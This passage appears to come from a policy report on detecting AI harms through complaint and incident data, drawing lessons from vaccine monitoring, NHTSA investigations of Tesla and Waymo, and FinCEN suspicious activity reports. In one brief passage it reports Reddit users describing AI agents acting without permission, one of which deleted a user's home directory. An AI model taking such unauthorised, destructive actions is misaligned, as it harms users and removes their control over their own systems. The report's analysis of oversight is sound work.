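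The CDC published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers also had to estimate part of the usage base by multiplying the two shares. They conclude only that the test might have found the pattern with less data than researchers actually used.

### Mortgage refusals

The mortgage experiment is closer to the problem of an AI system that makes decisions about people. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in American lending decisions in 2019, even among applicants with healthy finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether reports from rejected applicants could have revealed such disparities. They took 183,000 refusals by three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income.

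No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated who would. In one scenario, 90 percent of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10 percent of those who were struggling did. In another, every rejected applicant reported. In the least favourable scenario, 90 percent of struggling applicants and 10 percent of financially healthy ones reported, so most reports did not describe the harm in question.

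The table shows how many reports each version of the test needed on average, with the vaccine results for comparison. The mortgage ranges cover the three scenarios.

| Version | Men aged 18 to 29, β from 2 to 3 | Mortgages, β = 1.2 | Mortgages, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 69 to 111 | 1,065 to 2,002 | 14,072 at best; no alarm within 40,000 reports at worst |
| Narrow margin | 34 to 70 | 60 to 85 | 935 to 4,959 |
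| Betting | 61 to 80 | 403 to 638 | 4,629 to 16,425 |

The mortgage alarms took longer because the groups were smaller and the disparities less extreme. A modest increase in β also made a large difference. An agency could start with a low β and raise it later without collecting new data.

The narrow-margin test was fastest but less reliable. In the least favourable scenario, with β at 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than other applicants. The groups the betting test flagged first had average relative risks between 1.65 and 1.98. The betting test looks like the best choice for an agency that can wait for a few hundred or a few thousand reports.

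These results are better than the β/b formula guarantees. In the least favourable scenario, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average. With β at 1.8, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 1.8/2.7, or about 0.67, which does not rule out that the group suffered less harm than average. The test still found harmed groups, but an agency could not have known from the reports that they were harmed. The researchers could check only because they had every lending decision, including those nobody would have reported.

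### Publicity, small groups and unexpected harms

The basic test assumes that each report is an independent draw from a stable pattern of reporting, but complaints about AI products often come in waves after a news story or lawsuit. Suppose the version behind Ruth's assistant had produced the expected 10 of 200 reports, and a television programme then prompted 53 more users of that version to report. The agency would have 63 reports about that version out of 253, enough for an alarm even if the version was no worse than the others. The researchers note that other statistical models can relax the independence assumption, but an agency would still have to estimate how much the programme had changed people's willingness to report.

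The test is also slow to detect faults that affect small groups, even when the harm is severe. If a version with 5 percent of usage consistently produced 25 percent of reports, the wide-margin test would typically raise an alarm after about 240 reports. For a version with 0.5 percent of usage and 2.5 percent of reports, which is the same degree of over-representation, the test would need about 27,000. A fault that affects only speakers of a minority language, or customers of one small bank, could therefore go unnoticed for years.

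Most importantly for early detection, somebody has to choose which harm to look for before the test can begin. The researchers selected vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, a choice that doctors' case studies could have suggested in 2021. An AI product can fail in ways that nobody has described yet, and counting reports will not reveal a harm that the agency has not thought to look for.

### Finding new harms in what people write

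Software can help with that choice by sorting free text into topics. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, did this with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI and summarised each one. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. It then assigned the posts to these categories.

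The researchers did not give the model an existing list of harms, and it produced some categories that expert lists lack. One was grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. About 8,500 posts were about this grief, and their number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The number of posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026. One user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

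The team checked samples by hand at each stage:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting posts about AI harm | 100 posts | 70% of selected posts were relevant; the model found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample |
| Summarising | 100 posts | 93% described a harm that was in the post; 96% included the main harm |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89% of labels were correct |

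The 97 percent figure is probably too high for the whole collection. Half of the sampled posts were ones the model had selected and half were ones it had rejected, and the figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered selected ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was also relevant, the model missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80 percent of the total. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. If 30 percent of the 575,000 selected posts were irrelevant, more than 170,000 of them were false matches.

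Even people struggled with the categories. Two researchers who judged the model's labels agreed on only 72 percent of the posts. User frustration was by far the largest category, at 45 percent of posts, and much of it was routine complaints about products. An agency that used the same method on its own narratives would need to filter out these complaints without losing serious ones.

Rowe and colleagues argue that their method could detect harms in days rather than months. They show that posts changed within days of product changes, but they built their categories from all 18 months of data and already knew when the products had changed. They did not run the system live or measure its false alarm rate. The method can also miss rare problems. The researchers found some posts on subjects such as weapons development, but too few to form a category, and three complaints about delusions could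 be missed for the same reason.

Reddit posts come with no figures for overall usage to compare them against. A rise in posts may reflect more use, more discussion or more harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public. The method is therefore better for finding problems to investigate than for measuring them. An agency could use it to identify a new kind of complaint, calculate the reporting ratio from its own files, and then ask the developer for the usage figures that the sequential test requires.

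### Sorting harms by phase

Public health agencies also have to describe outbreaks with incomplete data, and they often do so in phases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning a high and stable rate
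5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The phase is estimated by correcting the number of incidents for reporting delays, dividing it by a measure of usage where one exists, and adjusting for media attention. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories.

The researchers could check the results for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. They assigned phases separately to the news-based incidents and the official collision reports, then compared the two month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. On a standard scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the result was 0.062.

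The news-based database contained at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. In more than half of the months, the database had no incidents, although California recorded at least one collision in each of those months. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, but that decline could have been due to chance.

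Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases and use the statistics as one input. They try this themselves by reading the incident reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise, two self-driving car companies, expanded or withdrew in California. Their account is plausible, but they already had the collision records and knew the industry's history. A fair test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official data.

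The researchers then applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents, where no official record exists. They counted the stars people had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a substitute for usage. They found a lasting increase in March 2022 and called deepfakes "endemic" from then on. The finding survived changes to several statistical settings, but this does not show that stars track how many deepfakes people make. The full six-phase rules put deepfakes in the "mitigated" phase, but the researchers judged them "unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any outside intervention had produced a lasting reduction.

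Such labels can spread quickly. A blog post on the AI Incident Database's site described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Sorting harms by trend

A simpler scheme compares two periods. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate how much harm occurred in each period and how many opportunities for harm there were, which they call exposure. They then classify the change:

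| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the data are too weak or the change is too small, they call the trend "unclassifiable".

Their main example is Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, which they estimate at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. After allowing for uncertainty, they assign probabilities of 58.6 percent to the classification "mitigating", 31.6 percent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent to "escalating".

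"Mitigating" is a poor label for a year in which, by the same estimate, 1.6 million more conversations went wrong. The verdict also relies heavily on OpenAI's figures. The company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to both years and to all major chatbots. The falling failure rate comes from OpenAI's tests of successive models on especially difficult conversations. Errors that are the same in both years would largely cancel out. But if newer models improved more in OpenAI's tests than in ordinary use, the trend would be wrong, and outsiders have no independent figures to check it against.

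Public incident records couldn't provide them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries that described whole groups of users or chatbots instead of individual incidents. An analyst who relied on that total would have reported at least a 5,000-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

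Comparing whole years also hides short episodes. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 lasted only a few days, so it would hardly affect an annual total. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and say their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm.

The method is most useful when it shows analysts what they don't know. Mengesha and colleagues judged deepfake scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks unclassifiable because attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt, and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a rough estimate of how many people might be targets. This caution is hard to reconcile with the confident "endemic" label for deepfakes, even though that label covered more than scams. Unless someone can measure how many deepfakes people make or how many scams they attempt, "unclassifiable" is the better-supported label.

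## Car defects: from drivers' complaints to recalls

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a company to fix a dangerous defect and can demand the usage figures that AI incident researchers usually have to estimate. Because much driving software now learns its behaviour from data, NHTSA has the most developed system through which complaints about an AI product can lead to a compulsory fix. Congress strengthened that system after NHTSA failed to act on a warning from an insurer.

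### Firestone and early warning reports

In 1998 Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, found 21 claims in which the tread had come off Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers. He emailed NHTSA, which did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes and more owners complained. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked the failures to more than 200 deaths.

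Unlike the drivers, who had each seen one failed tyre, Boyden could see claims from all over the country. The manufacturers knew even more. Ford had begun replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but no law required it to tell NHTSA.

Congress responded in late 2000 with the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to regularly send NHTSA claims of death and injury, counts of complaints and warranty claims, and reports from their dealers and staff. NHTSA's case summaries have two columns for these early warning reports, and both contain only zeros for the four investigations of driving software discussed below. One likely reason is that manufacturers sort most of this information by component, which suits tyres better than software.

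In 2021, NHTSA also issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes if driver-assistance or self-driving software was running within 30 seconds of the impact. These compulsory reports have been much more useful in the recent cases.

### The steps to a recall

1. **Complaint.** An owner describes the problem and gives the vehicle identification number, a 17-character code unique to each car. Anyone can also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes a petition that concerns about 1,000 vehicles.
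2. **Screening.** Staff compare complaints with crash reports and news stories. They need no minimum number of complaints to go further, and screening has no fixed length.
3. **Preliminary evaluation.** Investigators assess how common and how dangerous the problem is. NHTSA has long given four months as the usual length, but recent cases have taken much longer.
4. **Information request.** During an investigation, NHTSA can require the company to hand over data and documents. It gave Tesla about seven weeks in the case on red lights.
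5. **Engineering analysis.** Investigators study the suspected defect in more depth, usually with a target of about a year. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.
6. **Recall.** NHTSA asks the company to fix the defect. If the company refuses, the agency can hear its objections, make a formal finding and order a recall.

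Most companies recall voluntarily, and they can do so at any step. An investigation can also end without a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had updated the software, and the roughly 100 reported crashes had injured nobody, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

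The information request supplies most of what complaint forms leave out. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to list every US vehicle with its "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), which drives the car but requires the driver to watch constantly. Tesla also had to state how many miles these vehicles had covered each month with the software on and off. NHTSA asked for the time, place and software version for every relevant complaint, crash report and lawsuit. It also asked for Tesla's own tests, every related change to the software, and whether Tesla planned a recall. NHTSA arranged to send Tesla copies of the complaints it had received from drivers.

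Companies have a strong reason to answer NHTSA's information requests. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to the self-driving taxi company Waymo, warned of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. But the agency can be flexible about deadlines, and it gave Tesla an extra five weeks, until 23 February, to supply its vehicle and mileage figures (NHTSA, 2026).

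### Sudden braking: 1,182 complaints and 25,731 reports

In November 2021 NHTSA began receiving more complaints that Teslas were braking on open highways with nothing in front of them. It had 99 by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened a preliminary evaluation covering 695,000 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists a final count of 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports held by Tesla, about 22 times as many. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 in total, so outside sources apparently added fewer than 200 cases to Tesla's. An agency's complaints can rarely be compared with a company's own records in this way, and some drivers presumably told neither.

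The complaints were still enough for NHTSA to recognise a pattern. Publicity probably helped, because complaints rose around the time of an earlier recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation. Tesla's data also suggested a possible cause, since some of the change in reports coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA sent its first information request in May 2022, after both updates, so the request cannot have prompted them. The earlier complaints might have, but Tesla was also hearing from its own customers.

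NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring any action. It had found no crashes and considered the danger low, but did not rule out a defect.

### Red lights and glare: what drivers notice

Two investigations of FSD drew on very different sources. One concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. The other concerns crashes in glare, fog or dust in which the software failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired. The table is based on NHTSA's case summaries and its December request to Tesla.

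| | Red lights and wrong lanes | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 7 October 2025 | 17 October 2024 |
| Owners' complaints | 44 at opening; 62 by December 2025 | 0 by March 2026 |
| Compulsory crash reports | 11 at opening; 14 by December | 7 |
| Other sources | 3 media reports at opening; 4 by December | 2 reports from Tesla |
| Total | 58 at opening; 80 by December | 9 |
| Crashes | 14 at opening | 9 |

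When NHTSA opened the red-light case, three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the 14 other reports. Most owners described dangerous moments that ended safely, which Tesla had no duty to report. In 2024, a driver in Houston complained that the software "is not recognizing traffic signals", according to TribLive, and said Tesla staff had seen the fault on a test drive and would not fix it. If so, Tesla knew about that driver's problem well before NHTSA opened its investigation.

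Drivers can recognise this failure because they know what a red light means and can see the car moving through it. They may also brake in time and report it afterwards. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, suggesting the fault was repeatable. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records that the agency worked with state police and transport officials on the Joppa incidents, and that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that intersection. It doesn't establish whether NHTSA's inquiries prompted Tesla to act.

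In the visibility case, part of the alleged fault is a missing warning. Drivers cannot easily notice that the software should have alerted them, and the car may seem to be driving normally until it hits something. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave an alert about its cameras only immediately before impact or not at all. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Lack of publicity probably does not explain the absence of complaints. The visibility investigation had been public for 17 months and still listed none, while the red-light investigation gained 18 in its first two months. Running a red light may be the more common failure, though, and some drivers who had trouble in glare may have blamed the weather or themselves.

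Compulsory reports can reveal failures that drivers miss, but only if companies file them promptly and have adequate records. Tesla did not report a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, and it began developing an update to its detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

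Waymo reported much more quickly when one of its taxis hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. It told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek reported at the time that the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related. The red-light investigation was still open, and NHTSA was also looking into how Tesla reports crashes.

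### School buses: cameras instead of complaints

A self-driving taxi has no driver to file a complaint, and often no passenger either. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi illegally passing a stopped school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, listing only that incident. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's taxis were covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

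Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had designed its taxis to avoid blocking buses. The new release changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some taxis that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, although the two may be separate events. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company decided on a fix on 30 October. By 17 November every affected taxi had the update.

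Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's taxis. Its buses carry cameras, including some that record vehicles passing an extended stop sign. The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, cited the district's count in a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and asked whether the company planned a recall.

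Waymo decided eight days later to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December, 54 days after the investigation opened. The investigation never reached an engineering analysis. But Waymo refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

All the taxis already had the software update before the recall, but the recall put a dated fix on record, so outsiders could check whether the problem continued. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo taxi stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes the incident in *Automated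 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The school district is a party to the NTSB's investigation. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That doesn't prove the fix failed, because one incident involved a remote worker's mistake, which was a different problem, and five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential,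 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

This case meets the three conditions for early detection better than any of the chatbot cases. NHTSA had a report before Waymo decided on the fix, suspected a wider pattern, and probably influenced the decision to recall. Its effect on the software is less clear, because Waymo's own monitoring had already found the behaviour. Also, the crucial outside evidence came from a television station and a school district, not from customers.

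### Gaps in NHTSA's data

In a letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to collect more data. Companies that file compulsory crash reports don't have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. When there is no crash, they also don't have to report traffic violations, near misses or blocked ambulances. The senators added that Tesla routinely hides details of its crashes by labeling them confidential business information.

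Tesla's public safety statistics can't fill these gaps. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a collision, NHTSA would want a report, but Tesla would leave the crash out of its statistics. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla.

NHTSA describes the compulsory reports as an early warning tool and says it did not design them for comparing companies' safety records. That is a reasonable defence, since a single fatal crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But the staff who screen the reports have no data on how much the vehicles are driven, so they cannot put the number of crashes in context. NHTSA can demand mileage figures once it opens an investigation, although in the red-light case they were not due until four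 and a half months later.

The compulsory reports exclude incidents without a crash, which is a more serious weakness for early detection. They would have left out the school bus violations and nearly all the dangerous moments that owners described in the red-light case.

### What would work for chatbots

NHTSA benefits from four features of cars that chatbots mostly lack.

A vehicle identification number connects a complaint to one car, so NHTSA can remove duplicates and ask the manufacturer which software the car was running. A conversation number could do the same for a chatbot if the developer or deployer kept a record of the conversation and an agency could demand it. Ruth, the invented bank customer, would only need to copy the number from her screen.

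Other people can also see bad driving. A bus camera can record a taxi breaking a well-known traffic law, but usually only the user sees what a chatbot writes, and there may be no simple rule for judging it. The bank chatbots' "doom loops" were as obvious to customers as a car running a red light, but the failure of Ruth's assistant was harder to notice, like that of a car in glare. To catch these less obvious failures early, an agency would need compulsory reports from companies or its own tests.

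NHTSA knows roughly how many cars a problem could affect. It estimated 2,882,566 cars on the day it opened the red-light investigation. For Ruth's complaint, an agency would have to get the equivalent figure from the developer and the banks.

Finally, NHTSA usually knows which company must fix the problem. Tesla makes both the car and its driving software, and Waymo owns the taxis it recalled. Ruth's bank could blame the model, while the developer could blame the bank's instructions to it, so an agency would have to question both. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could then correct it for every bank at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its faulty ChatGPT update. If the banks ran their own downloaded copies, each would have to install the correction itself.

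## Banks as detectors and the lessons of suspicious activity reports

Unlike a carmaker's duty to report crashes, which are easy to recognise, a bank's duty to report begins with a suspicion. A US financial firm that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports from banks, casinos, money transfer companies and others, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

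### What a bank can see

Ruth, the invented bank customer, knows about one text message and one payment. Her bank has years of her transactions and can see that she has never sent $6,200 to a stranger. The bank that receives the money may see that dozens of people in different states have paid the same new account, and that its owner empties it within hours. Neither the victims nor the developer of whatever AI tool the criminal used could see this pattern.

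A bank can sometimes spot a fraud before the victim has paid. Victims of cryptocurrency investment scams often have to raise the money first, and PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* points out that a bank may see this before it can prove that the final payment is fraudulent. The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* describes a man who withdrew almost $150,000 from his retirement account and borrowed against his home. Lenders had twice refused him a personal loan, and he had said he needed the money for a venture his online romantic partner recommended.

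Banks also receive AI forgeries. FinCEN's (2024) alert on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video, audio or text made with AI, describes criminals who altered or generated photographs for driver's licences and passports. Some combined the photographs with stolen or invented personal details to open accounts, which they used to receive money from other frauds. Banks often found the forgeries only when they re-examined the account-opening documents. A reverse image search can sometimes match a customer's photograph to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. An applicant's behaviour can also be a warning sign, such as reporting repeated technical glitches during a live video check or using a webcam plug-in that plays a prepared recording.

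Recordings of cloned voices are harder to collect because criminals mostly use the voices on relatives and employees. Deborah Del Mastro, who thought she heard her daughter sobbing, had only her memory of the call. But if a criminal phones a bank in a customer's cloned voice, the bank may have a recording.

### When a payment says something about a model

This evidence is good for detecting AI-enabled fraud because the money usually ends up with someone who shouldn't have it. Most AI failures leave no such trace. The burns from the washing-machine instructions involved no suspicious payment, and a transfer that a customer makes on an assistant's bad advice can look normal.

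Ruth's case involves both, and her bank could still miss the AI failure. Its fraud team would investigate the account that received her money. The assistant's mistake is recorded in the chat logs, which payment monitoring doesn't cover. If the bank filed a suspicious activity report, it would probably describe the criminal but not the assistant.

Even clear evidence of AI-enabled fraud rarely shows which model was used. Many products can generate a face, and FinCEN warns that criminals can modify open-source tools to get around the tools' controls. Developers cannot withdraw a tool that people are running on their own computers.

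Sometimes, though, a bank can identify the product used to make a forgery by examining the image's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file, which may name the software. A developer that received such a file could check whether its product still produces fake licences on request. One successful forgery would show that the safeguard can fail, even if the developer did not know how much the product is used. A count of forgeries would only help it judge how often the safeguard fails.

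Payments can also expose businesses that sell abusive material. FinCEN (2025) learned from financial firms' reports that people who create or buy illicit AI-generated content often pay with cryptocurrency or prepaid cards. An investigator who traces the payments might find the seller and, through the seller, the AI model used to make the material.

The best evidence would come from a bank's own AI agent. If the agent pays an invoice twice or sends money to the wrong supplier, the bank has the instruction, the agent's log and the payment. But a suspicious activity report would be the wrong form for reporting the error, since there may have been no crime.

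### From an alert to an investigation

A suspicious activity report goes through five steps:

1. **Alert.** Monitoring software flags a payment that breaks a rule or does not fit the customer's history. An employee or a customer can also raise the concern.
2. **Review.** An analyst at the bank looks for an innocent explanation.
3. **Filing.** US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them, or 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect. The form has fields for people, accounts, amounts and types of activity, and a narrative in which the bank explains its suspicion. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed.
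4. **Search.** The report enters FinCEN's database, which investigators at 464 agencies can search directly.
5. **Use.** An investigator either finds the report while working on an existing case or opens a new case because of it.

A 30-day deadline is far too slow to save Ruth's money. FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program that works with foreign governments to recover stolen funds. In fiscal 2025 it handled cases worth $362.6 million. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million, about a quarter of the total.

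The IRS's criminal investigators publish the clearest figures on how the reports are used. In fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had a main subject who appeared in at least one report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires the reports. Only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a report, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. Reports were therefore available to support about seven and a half times as many investigations as they started. The FTC's testimony about Consumer Sentinel did not include a similar breakdown.

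It is much harder to find out what happens to an average report. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes whose subjects appeared in about 20,100 suspicious activity reports, equal to 0.4 percent of a year's filings. The true rate of use must be higher, because other agencies also search the database and a report may become useful years later. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

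Banks rarely learn whether their suspicious activity reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't give banks feedback. Without knowing which reports led to arrests, banks have little basis for writing better ones.

Access to the reports is also uneven. More than 85 percent of federal law enforcement offices have direct access to the database, compared with 54 percent of state offices and 1 percent of local agencies, according to GAO figures in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Teams of investigators partly make up for this. They meet regularly in 94 federal court districts to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency, according to the IRS.

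### A search term for deepfakes

In its deepfake alert of 13 November 2024, FinCEN asked banks that suspected deepfake fraud to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the suspicious activity report's note to FinCEN and again in the narrative. Daniels (2024) testified to Congress that such terms help FinCEN and law enforcement find and review reports on a particular topic.

Without the term, an analyst would have to guess how thousands of firms describe the same thing. One bank might write "AI-generated licence", another "synthetic identity" and a third "altered photo". Adding a term requires no new law and no change to the form, so FinCEN can add one as soon as it notices a new type of fraud. It added another in July 2026 for student aid fraud, according to Orrick (2026).

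FinCEN's label should be more reliable than the FBI's, because a bank applies it after examining the document or account, while the FBI's depends on victims mentioning AI. But FinCEN asks banks to use the label and doesn't require it, and a bank that is fooled by a forgery won't use it. The label also doesn't identify the AI product.

Labels are of little use to outsiders until someone counts the reports that carry them. The table shows how long FinCEN took to publish an analysis after each of four of its alerts.

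| Subject | Alert | Published analysis | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial abuse of older people | June 2022 | April 2024 | 22 months |
| Check fraud linked to mail theft | February 2023 | September 2024 | 18 months |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | September 2023 | September 2026 | 36 months |
| Deepfake fraud | November 2024 | None listed by June 2026 | At least 19 months |

In June 2026, FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses* listed no study of deepfakes. The alert's term was still in use, since in February FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) had referred banks to the alert for filing instructions. In March, the Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) repeated the alert's finding that criminals had opened accounts with suspected AI forgeries, but it gave no number of bank reports. It used the FBI's count of victim complaints to show the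 scale of AI-enabled fraud.

FinCEN's cryptocurrency analysis shows what a deepfake study could offer. In an alert, FinCEN (2023) asked banks to use the term "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" when reporting scams in which the perpetrator gains a victim's trust before taking their savings. FinCEN's later analysis covered 33,904 reports, filed by about 1,300 firms between the day of the alert and the end of 2025, with $12.7 billion in suspected scam activity. Each firm typically saw only one phase of a scam, such as a withdrawal from a retirement account or a purchase of cryptocurrency, but the analysts could put the phases together.

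The Record adds that the number of reports grew by nearly 11 percent a month. Some of that growth may have come from banks learning to recognise and label the scam. A count of deepfake reports would have the same weakness, but the reports could still show which kinds of forged document were getting past which kinds of check. If that information took three years to arrive, it would be mostly useless to an AI developer, whose product would have changed many times by then.

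### The crying wolf model

A bank risks a fine if it misses a crime, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out that when the fines become too large, banks report payments that are less and less suspicious, and the government finds it harder to tell which reports matter.

A simplified version of the argument needs only three quantities. Let p be the probability that a payment is criminal, F the fine for failing to report a crime, and c the cost of filing a report. Assume that the authorities eventually discover every crime. The bank's expected fine for staying silent is p × F, so it reports whenever

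p × F > c

or, put another way, whenever p is greater than c ÷ F. A higher fine lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank reports.

Suppose a report costs $100 and a bank's monitoring software flags three groups of payments:

- 100 very suspicious payments, of which 50 percent are criminal
- 1,000 somewhat suspicious payments, of which 5 percent are criminal
- 10,000 barely suspicious payments, of which 0.1 percent are criminal

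The police can investigate 100 reports and have to choose them at random. The last column gives the number of crimes they would find on average.

| Fine per missed crime | Payments reported | Crimes among them | Share that are criminal | Crimes the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| $1 million | 11,100 | 110 | 1% | 1 |

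With a fine of $100, even a very suspicious payment carries an expected fine of only $50, so the bank reports nothing. At $1,000, it reports the very suspicious payments, and the police find 50 crimes. At $1 million, it reports everything. The government then holds information about more than twice as many crimes as at $1,000, but the police find only one.

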